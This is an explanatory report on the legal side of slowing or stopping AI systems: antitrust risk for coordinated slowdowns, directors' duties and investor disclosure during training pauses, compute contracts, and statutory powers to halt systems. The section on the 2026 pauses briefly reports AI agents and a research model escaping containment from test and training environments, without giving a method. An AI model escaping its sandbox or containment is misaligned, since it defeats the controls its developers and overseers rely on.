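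According to the complaint, the law gives competitors no authority to decide "among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The argument has some force even if Amodei is right about the danger. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and an antitrust lawyer could use the same words to describe what a cartel does for its members.

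### How the Sherman Act applies

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Read literally, it would ban most business contracts, so the Supreme Court has long applied it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that separate companies made an agreement that unreasonably restrained trade. A single company that decides on its own to slow down has made no such agreement, so the subscribers can concede that point without weakening their case.

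**Agreement.** *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) is the leading case on what a complaint must contain. Telephone and internet customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories, mainly because none had entered a neighbour's. The Supreme Court held that similar behaviour plus a bare claim of conspiracy was not enough. A complaint must give facts that make an agreement plausible before a court will make the companies bear the expense of handing over their records. The customers' complaint failed even though it quoted one chief executive's public remark that invading a rival's territory might earn a quick dollar but "doesn't make it right".

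The AI subscribers have more evidence than that, because the leaders publicly answered one another. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely did so. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them without evidence of a meeting, partly because each would have lost business by acting alone. An essay urging every rival to slow down somewhat resembles that letter. The July statement strengthens the comparison because its signatories acknowledged that slowing alone was commercially hard.

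The distributors, however, changed their contracts. To win damages, the subscribers must show that an agreement injured them, which requires an actual slowdown caused by that agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can act even without an agreement. In 2006 it acted against a coupon publisher whose chief executive had used an earnings call to invite a rival to stop competing on price, although the rival had not accepted. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the statute the FTC used.

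**Unreasonable restraint.** Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, that is, without examining their effects. These include price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up customers and plain agreements to restrict output. Good motives do not excuse them. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C. who had jointly refused to take on new poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though better pay might have improved the defence their clients received.

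Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market. The defendants must then show that it also benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefits.

The choice between the two approaches often decides the case. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" with one in which companies jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables. The first looks like a restriction on output and the second like a legitimate joint project. Even the first is not a standard output case, though, because a company could sell as many subscriptions as before while improving its models more slowly. The nearest precedent is probably from 1969, when the Justice Department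 accused the big American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled, so the case produced no ruling on an agreement about the pace of innovation. It still shows why enforcers are wary of such agreements, since the public would have had cleaner air if the car makers had competed.

**Safety as a justification.** The most difficult precedent for the AI companies is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from giving clients prices to compare before choosing whom to hire. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work, making bridges and buildings dangerous.

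The Supreme Court refused to weigh this argument. Under the rule of reason, a court asks how an agreement affects competition, and the Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would effectively repeal the statute. If competition in some trade is too dangerous, the remedy must come from Congress.

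Amodei's essay blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" on safety, which is close to the engineers' argument. The danger he describes is much larger than that of a badly built bridge, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on the size of the danger. It also wouldn't help to argue that the harm falls on the public and not on customers, because a collapsing bridge harms the public too. The one argument the companies could still make under the engineers' case is that a safety standard promotes competition by making customers more willing to buy AI, since the Court accepted that some professional rules can promote competition.

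**Damages.** The Clayton Act of 1914 entitles anyone injured by an antitrust violation to three times their loss, plus legal fees. If 40 million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month for a year, their loss would be $480 million and the award $1.44 billion. Any one defendant could be ordered to pay all of it and, under a 1981 Supreme Court ruling, could not make the others contribute. A smaller company would therefore risk far more by joining a pact than its market share suggests.

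The subscribers would struggle to prove a figure like that because they would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the slowdown. Still, a company deciding whether to join a pact must consider the possibility of a large award as well as the likely award. An article in the legal publication Lawfare, published before the suit, argued that the perception of antitrust risk alone can discourage cautious companies from working together on safety.

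### The companies' likely defences

None of the four companies had publicly answered the allegations by 19 September, and no ruling appears to have been reported by early December. Defendants in an antitrust class action usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss it, and the judge would then apply the test from *Twombly*.

The companies' best defence is that they made no agreement. Altman promised to admit evaluators, which is the first step of Amodei's plan and one that any company can take alone. Musk's three words contain no policy. Amodei was asking for permission to hold certain conversations, which suggests that the companies had not yet bargained over limits. The July statement came from employees, who cannot normally commit their employers by signing a public letter.

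The subscribers can point to some private contact between the companies. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Another Lawfare article quotes a leading AI company's expectation that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Competitors may lawfully watch one another and react, so one such promise is weak evidence of an agreement. If several companies published matching promises and then acted on them, the promises would start to look like an offer and its acceptance. On the public evidence, the four companies endorsed the idea of slowing down but did not settle how much to slow down, when to start or how to check. Unless the complaint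 includes unreported facts about private meetings, the claim that the companies made an agreement is probably its weakest part.

A second defence covers appeals to government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers. The same protection should cover Amodei's request for a waiver. It should also cover AI companies' requests to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, reported in October in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The subscribers concede most of this argument.

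The protection ends when companies apply their own rules instead of asking for them. Amodei also wrote, in a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that because laws take time, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards". In 1988 the Supreme Court denied this protection to a maker of steel conduit, the piping that carries electrical wires. The company and its allies had filled a meeting of a private fire-safety association with supporters who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. Many states routinely turned that code into law, but the vote was a private decision by people with a financial interest in the outcome.

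Government encouragement does not protect such an agreement from antitrust law either. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes its promises of internal controls, outside auditors and regular meetings to develop industry standards. The accord is not legally enforceable, and the published summary mentions no limit on the speed of development. If the signatories agreed on a limit at those meetings, the president's approval would not by itself be a defence. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had jointly propped up petrol prices were not immune just because officials had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it.

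The third defence is that companies were only developing safety standards, which the law treats fairly generously. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By analogy, AI companies could tell each other about jailbreaks, model vulnerabilities and incidents. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation as riskier, because they bear directly on what each company will sell and when. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research projects some protection, and those that notify the government are liable only for actual rather than triple damages. The Act covers research that companies do together, so it offers little to companies that agree to slow down.

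A capability checkpoint has features of both a safety standard and a slowdown. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate must pass specified safety tests before its developer goes further. Each company keeps its own timetable, but the checkpoint delays whichever company is ahead. A court would probably ask whether the tests measure danger or only cause delay, and whether newer competitors can afford them.

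### Waiver, guidance or law

Amodei and Altman disagree about whether the companies need any legal change. Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework for safety but did not think companies had "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation". Lehane also saw no need for a waiver to let the companies talk about safety. The disagreement is partly about what the companies would discuss. Existing law probably allows them to compare test results, as Altman and Lehane assume, but a joint limit on the pace of training would be much riskier without new legal protection.

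Officials have mostly sided with Altman on the law, though some also distrust the companies' motives. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination would protect them from new rivals. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, made a similar complaint. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would vote for an exemption.

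The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. Two suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert cited the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all, but still preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published the answers without names or numbers, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is.

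Guidance would not do what Amodei wanted, because it governs only what the agencies choose to prosecute:

| Measure | Who can grant it | Effect on a suit by subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance or a business review letter | Justice Department or FTC | A court may find it persuasive but need not follow it |
| Antitrust exemption | Congress | Blocks the suit, within the exemption's terms |
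| A law that sets the pace of development | Congress | A company that slows down to obey the law has made no private agreement |

Even if Woodward had approved the companies' plans in writing, subscribers could still have sued. State governments could have too, because they also enforce federal antitrust law. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia have told federal agencies that they oppose exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. Companies also have less general guidance since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies have been taking comments on a replacement.

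Some academic proposals would offer stronger protection. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, looked for ways to let companies jointly test models and share information while keeping the core of competition law. A proposal in Lawfare suggested that Congress write safe harbours (defined conduct that the law will not punish) into existing statutes, or copy the exemption that already covers sharing information on cyber threats. Such an exemption would protect the information sharing, but it would not clearly cover a promise to train models more slowly, which is the conduct at issue in the suit.

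An existing law comes closer to a waiver for that. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the statute Hegseth had considered using against Anthropic, lets the executive branch approve voluntary agreements between competitors. Companies that keep to these agreements have a defence against antitrust suits. The government used Section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase supply, whereas to approve an AI slowdown, officials would have to explain how it served national defence. Trump had called the idea that AI would destroy humanity "a HOAX", so his administration seemed unlikely to try.

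By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The subscribers have said that they do not oppose such public rules, and under *Professional Engineers* such questions are for Congress. Until Congress acts, a company that wants to slow down can safely do so only on its own, and the staff who signed the July statement had said that competition made this very hard.

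## When one company pauses alone: investors, contracts and company law

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed their own development in 2026. Existing models stayed on sale, but the pauses are relevant to any safety measure that costs money, including withdrawing a model. US company law gives directors much more freedom to put safety ahead of profit than people often claim. A company that pauses faces greater risks from misdescribing the pause to investors, paying for idle computers and losing ground to rivals.

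### The pauses of 2026

After its agents escaped from a test environment in July, OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In this stage of training, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying its largest planned run "remains on hold" while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework.

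The new safeguards kept costing money after training resumed. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing it covers, and OpenAI said tighter security had caused significant costs and delays. The company also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

On 20 September a research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company acknowledged that such documents would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft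 or nuclear power.

Anthropic said no incident had prompted its own slowdown. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons he gave were to protect the model's weights better and to improve alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions), according to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had reassigned dozens of employees to safety and security and was moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

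Outsiders cannot check these dates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 all came out that autumn. The article still treats the delay as real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in a share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

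### What six weeks are worth

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the figure comes from the group's model of how AI research accelerates as AI does more of it. He thought the estimate was slightly low.

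A six-week delay amounts to only a few days because Anthropic postponed one training run and continued its other research. Its 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research would have a larger effect because it applies to every new model. If Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the group expected it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They note that research continues during a wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

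Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, since a company can lose much of its lead without delaying the whole field. The 2-to-3-day estimate also leaves out the stated purpose of the delay, which was to improve security for model weights. That security matters for stopping a system because a company cannot withdraw a stolen copy.

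If all American developers slowed down together, the revenue they lost would not necessarily go to Chinese developers, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. A company that pauses alone is more likely to lose revenue to competitors, because its customers can switch to an American rival.

### What directors owe shareholders

The belief that the law puts profit first usually rests on *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, a Michigan case from 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, although his company had a surplus of about $112 million. He wanted to spend the money on a new plant and cheaper cars, and said he hoped to spread the benefits of industry as widely as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and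 ordered the company to pay shareholders about $19 million. But it refused to block the new plant, because "judges are not business experts".

A training pause is a decision about how to run the business, so it is more like the plant than the dividend. American courts review such decisions under the business judgment rule, presuming that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that the directors had a personal conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. Otherwise the court will not ask whether the decision was wise.

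In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois appeal court applied this approach to the Chicago Cubs. Nineteen of the twenty major league baseball teams had floodlights, but the Cubs' president refused to install them. He reportedly thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. A shareholder sued over the lost ticket sales. The court dismissed the case because he had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

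*eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware case, shows a limit to this freedom. Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, charged for very few of its listings, and its two controlling shareholders did not want to maximise its profits. After eBay bought more than a quarter of the company, the two adopted a "poison pill" that would have diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. The court ruled that they could not use the pill to defend a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly" declined to maximise the company's value for its shareholders. It struck down the pill but did not order Craigslist to charge for more listings.

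Directors who pause training to prevent a theft of model weights or a wave of lawsuits can justify the pause as protecting shareholders, because either event would cost shareholders money. They would take a greater risk by saying that the pause could never benefit shareholders and that they did not care.

Directors of public benefit corporations have even more freedom to pause. Under Delaware law, they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Under the terms Delaware's attorney general accepted for OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, directors may consider only the company's mission on safety and security, not shareholders' financial interests. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, so its directors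 rely on the business judgment rule.

Shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation balances competing interests if together they hold 2 percent of its shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $106.45 on 30 November, about 18,800 shares would be enough. Winning would be much harder, because directors satisfy their duty if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound business judgment would approve their decision.

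Directors can also face liability for failing to act on safety. In 2015, listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors because he alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. These claims are hard to win because the shareholder must show bad faith, but an AI company's board would risk one if its systems repeatedly escaped from test environments and it did nothing.

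US company law therefore imposes almost no penalty on directors who pause for safety after an informed discussion. The law puts profit first mainly when a board sells control of the company and must seek the best price. Shareholders have more power through their votes, because they can replace directors whose caution they dislike, and other pressure can work faster. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, which had no duty to make profits for investors, dismissed Altman. Investors and most of the staff objected, and he was back within five days. The dispute was over his candour, not a pause, but it shows that a board's legal freedom does not guarantee that its decision will last.

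Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise may not show how investors viewed the delay, because the company had disclosed it a month earlier. Tech Trenches also points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy them.

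### What a company tells investors

A pause becomes a legal risk when a company's account of it misleads the people who buy its shares. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in such an offering can recover losses if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it had to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

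Investors who buy shares on the open market usually sue under Rule 10b-5, which requires proof that the company intended to deceive or was reckless. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate that rule. A company can usually pause without telling investors, but if it then tells them that its next model is on schedule, that statement is false.

Anthropic disclosed its delay in the risk section of its registration statement on 26 October. According to Tech Trenches, the company wrote that it had "recently" decided to put off pretraining "for more than a month" to harden its weights against theft, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company repeatedly told investors in its listing documents that it would have to balance safety against its commercial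 interests.

When a company discloses something that has already happened, it matters that the disclosure is in the past tense. In 2018 Google found that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, said in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue, because a warning that something might happen can mislead people when it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Anthropic would have run the same kind of risk if it had warned only that it might one day delay a model.

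Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives an offering price of $83, at which $81 billion represents about 976 million shares. If the price fell to $63 after a falsehood in the filing came to light, buyers who still held those shares could claim up to about $19.5 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could trace to other causes. Nothing suggests that the filing was false, but a misleading account of a pause could be much more expensive than the pause itself.

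Securities law also gives companies a reason to keep their safety promises vague. If a company told investors that it would stop training whenever a model passed a specified test of hacking ability, and then carried on, investors could point to a specific promise that the company had broken. Amodei promised to extend Anthropic's delay if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. That wording leaves the decision to Anthropic, so an investor would struggle to prove that the company had broken its promise.

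He also opposes weakening AI companies' ordinary liability for harm they cause through negligence, even when they have complied with safety regulations. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that companies should remain liable but doubts that Anthropic would recognise when it ought to stop.

### Computing power bought in advance

AI companies reserve computing power years ahead, often under "take-or-pay" contracts, which oblige the customer to pay whether or not it uses the machines. CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips, reported in its 2025 prospectus that such contracts brought in 96 percent of its 2024 revenue and lasted about four years on average. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud service.

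Suppose a developer rents machines for $1 billion a month (the figures here are invented). If it could cancel the rent during a six-week pause, it would save about $1.4 billion. Under a take-or-pay contract it must pay that amount anyway, and all of it is wasted if the machines sit idle. If the developer can use 80 percent of them to answer customers' requests or run safety experiments, it wastes only about $280 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both continued smaller-scale work during their pauses. A permanent halt with two years left on the contract would leave the developer owing $24 billion, and it could not keep that many machines busy for long without new models.

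Developers would find it hard to negotiate a right to stop paying, because the companies that build data centres borrow against their customers' promises. CoreWeave, for example, has pledged its chips and customer contracts as security for loans. A clause that let a customer suspend payment for safety reasons would make such a loan riskier, so lenders would charge more or refuse. In late November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Stability Report described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which could let trouble in one company spread more easily to others. A long pause by a major developer could cause such trouble.

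A company can afford a pause more easily if it raised its money by selling shares than by borrowing, because it has no date by which it must repay shareholders. Anthropic's $81 billion came from selling shares, so it could cover many months of rent without new revenue. A developer that had borrowed the same sum at 8 percent would owe about $540 million a month in interest before repaying any of the loan itself.

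### Who pays when the service stops

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic probably broke no contracts with ordinary customers, who had paid for existing models and had no right to the next one by a particular date. Contracts matter more when a provider withdraws a model that customers already use, but standard terms leave most of the resulting loss with the customer.

Anthropic's commercial terms in force in 2025 allowed it to suspend the service if it reasonably believed that the service was at risk or that the law forbade it to continue, and excluded liability for any resulting losses. The second ground fitted the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 well. It is less clear that a provider could rely on the clause if it found its own model dangerous, because the danger would come from the service. The provider could still end the contract, but Anthropic's terms required 30 days' notice.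 In its consumer terms, OpenAI promised notice and a refund of unused prepaid fees if it discontinued a service.

Promises about uptime add little. Amazon's agreement for Bedrock, the cloud platform on which it offers Claude and other models, set a target of 99.9 percent availability, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Below that, customers could claim a credit of 10 percent of the month's bill, rising to 25 percent below 99 percent availability and to the whole bill below 95 percent. Even if withdrawing a model counted as downtime, a customer that paid $100,000 a month and lost $1 million in sales because of the withdrawal would receive a credit of at most $100,000.

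Large customers can negotiate better terms, and courts do not always enforce exclusions as written. Under most contracts, though, the provider bears only a small share of *S* in the stopping condition, while the deployer bears a large one. This makes it cheaper for the provider to withdraw a dangerous model and gives deployers a strong reason to keep a fallback that does not depend on that provider.

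## Laws that grant or limit the power to stop an AI system

When contracts and company law leave a harmful system running, somebody outside the company may still have the legal power to stop it. Perez, who counted 241 interrupted AI systems, found that in most of the other cases either nobody had that power or whoever had it did not use it. Since 2024 legislators in Europe and Asia have created new powers to stop AI systems, and some have also protected systems already in place.

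### What Perez's incident study found

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the same 1,400 incidents for Perez from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Perez excluded 187 in which AI had played only an incidental part. Of the rest, 972 (about 80 percent) involved no stop.

He also asked whether a stop had been possible, and found no incident in which it was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require their use. In the remaining 126, someone would first have had to build the technology. His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists documented its racial skew and defendants challenged it, but no institution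 had the job of suspending it.

Among the 632 cases in which something was missing, the gap was usually technical when the harm was physical or the system was agentic. (An agentic system, such as a driverless car, pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision.) The technology was missing in 51 of the 64 cases that involved physical harm and in 30 of the 35 that involved agentic systems.

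Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm itself, so the 80 percent figure does not mean that four in five harmful systems kept running. For example, when a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but he recorded no stop because the harm was already over.

The split between legal and technical gaps is less reliable. Perez's rules classed harm from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal gaps. Without those cases, 175 legal gaps remain beside 126 technical ones, and the legal share falls from 80 to 58 percent. Before Perez resolved their differences, the two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent of incidents. When he re-read 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five.

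The study's coding is weakest for cases of lock-in. In 273 of the 972 cases, the models disagreed over whether a stop was available but unused or merely possible. Perez gives the example of an operator that could switch off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. An operator that keeps a system running because stopping is expensive is in the same position, and press reports of an incident seldom mention the expense. The study is therefore better evidence of how often outsiders lacked the power to force a stop than of why operators did not stop on their own.

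### Who may order a stop

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding power or duty to stop something, but only three of those cover stopping a system in operation: the EU AI Act, an older South Korean act and Vietnam's AI law. The other four cover stopping a service, a licence or a flow of information. California, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labels identifying AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

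The EU's main provisions cover "high-risk" systems, meaning those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and policing, or for safety in products such as medical devices.

| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The deployer's human overseer, with a "stop" button or similar procedure that the provider must build in | The overseer's judgment | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
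| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The provider, which must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | Reason to consider that the system breaks the Act | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer, which must suspend its use | "Reason to consider" that use as instructed may present a risk | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority, which can require withdrawal or recall within 15 working days | A risky system that breaks the Act | In force, but most duties on high-risk systems are not |
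| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60(3) | The head of any central government agency | "Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies" | In force |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers and providers, or a state agency | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| United States, AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A defined incident | Introduced in July 2026, not law |

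In the EU, an official who wants to halt a running AI system has to order its recall, because no public authority may shut it down directly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the Act, in which "recall" still covers disabling a system's use. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

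A deployer must suspend a high-risk system when it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may be risky, but the provider writes those instructions and the deployer usually cannot inspect the model. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger. Opacity weakens the trigger further, because a company that cannot see why its system gives a result may never have the "reason" that would oblige it to act. Responsibility can also move to a firm with less control. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider in law, even if the firm that trained the model still runs it. The original firm must then cooperate, but mainly so that the new provider can certify the system.

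Korea's provision has an independent trigger and requires compliance unless there is good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that it would work in an emergency because it spreads the power across the whole central government without giving any agency the staff or procedures to use it. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, adds only a power to order a company to end a violation, after an investigation.

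The United States has no AI law that lets an official halt a running system, so the government used export controls against Fable 5. Developers will report critical safety incidents to New York and California, but neither state's law gives the recipient the power to intervene. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off access and shut the system down. The Secretary could order these steps in proportion to an incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. The bill has one cosponsor. California's PAUSE Act, which also failed to become law in 2026, was narrower. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, a companion chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the conversation.

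American regulators have one severe remedy, which is to order a company to delete a model. Everalbum, a photo storage company, used its customers' pictures to train a face-recognition model without proper consent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the improperly collected biometric data, because deleting only the pictures would have left it with the model. The agency also accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters. In 2024 Rite Aid agreed to an order that bars it from using facial recognition in its shops for five years and requires it to delete the images and any models derived from them.

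A deletion order addresses the imbalance between operator and regulator more directly than a suspension does, because the operator cannot wait and then switch the model back on. But weights are easy to copy, and the Commission relied on each company's sworn statement that it had complied. The Commission has also used the remedy on companies whose models could be deleted without disrupting anyone else's work. Deleting a model that thousands of businesses had built products on would mostly harm companies that had done nothing wrong.

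Laws written before the AI boom can fill some of the gap in AI rules. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used the EU's general privacy law to ban OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority published conditions for the service's return, including better information for users and age checks, and ChatGPT came back after about four weeks. Perez finds no AI instrument that settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence, but the Italian order shows that a regulator using general privacy law can settle both.

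### Systems already on the market

The European stopping duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days before they would have applied and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment postponed the requirements without fixing this.

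Article 111(2) is less noticed but will matter for longer. The Act will apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". According to the amendment's preamble, this test applies to the type and model of system rather than to each copy, so a company that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can go on selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements.

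Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. One makes its first sale on 1 December 2027 and the other a day later. The Act requires only the second to build in a way for a human to halt the system. Say the first company later finds a fault that would cost €50,000 to correct, and full compliance with the Act would cost €300,000 (both figures are invented). If the correction counts as a significant change, the company loses its exemption and the repair costs €350,000 in total. The exemption therefore gives the company a reason to leave the fault alone.

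How often this happens will depend on what counts as significant. Elsewhere, the Act defines a "substantial modification" partly by reference to the system's initial conformity assessment, the check that a provider must complete before sale, but an exempt system may never have had one. Retraining a model on new data could count as routine maintenance or a new design, and companies will have an interest in calling it maintenance.

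Read literally, the exemption covers more than design requirements, because it provides that "this Regulation" does not apply to the operators of older systems. That would remove the provider's duty to fit a stop button, the deployer's duty to suspend use, and perhaps the national authority's power under Article 79. The Act's outright prohibitions still apply, as do privacy and product safety laws, so a data protection authority could still act, but only if the fault involved personal data.

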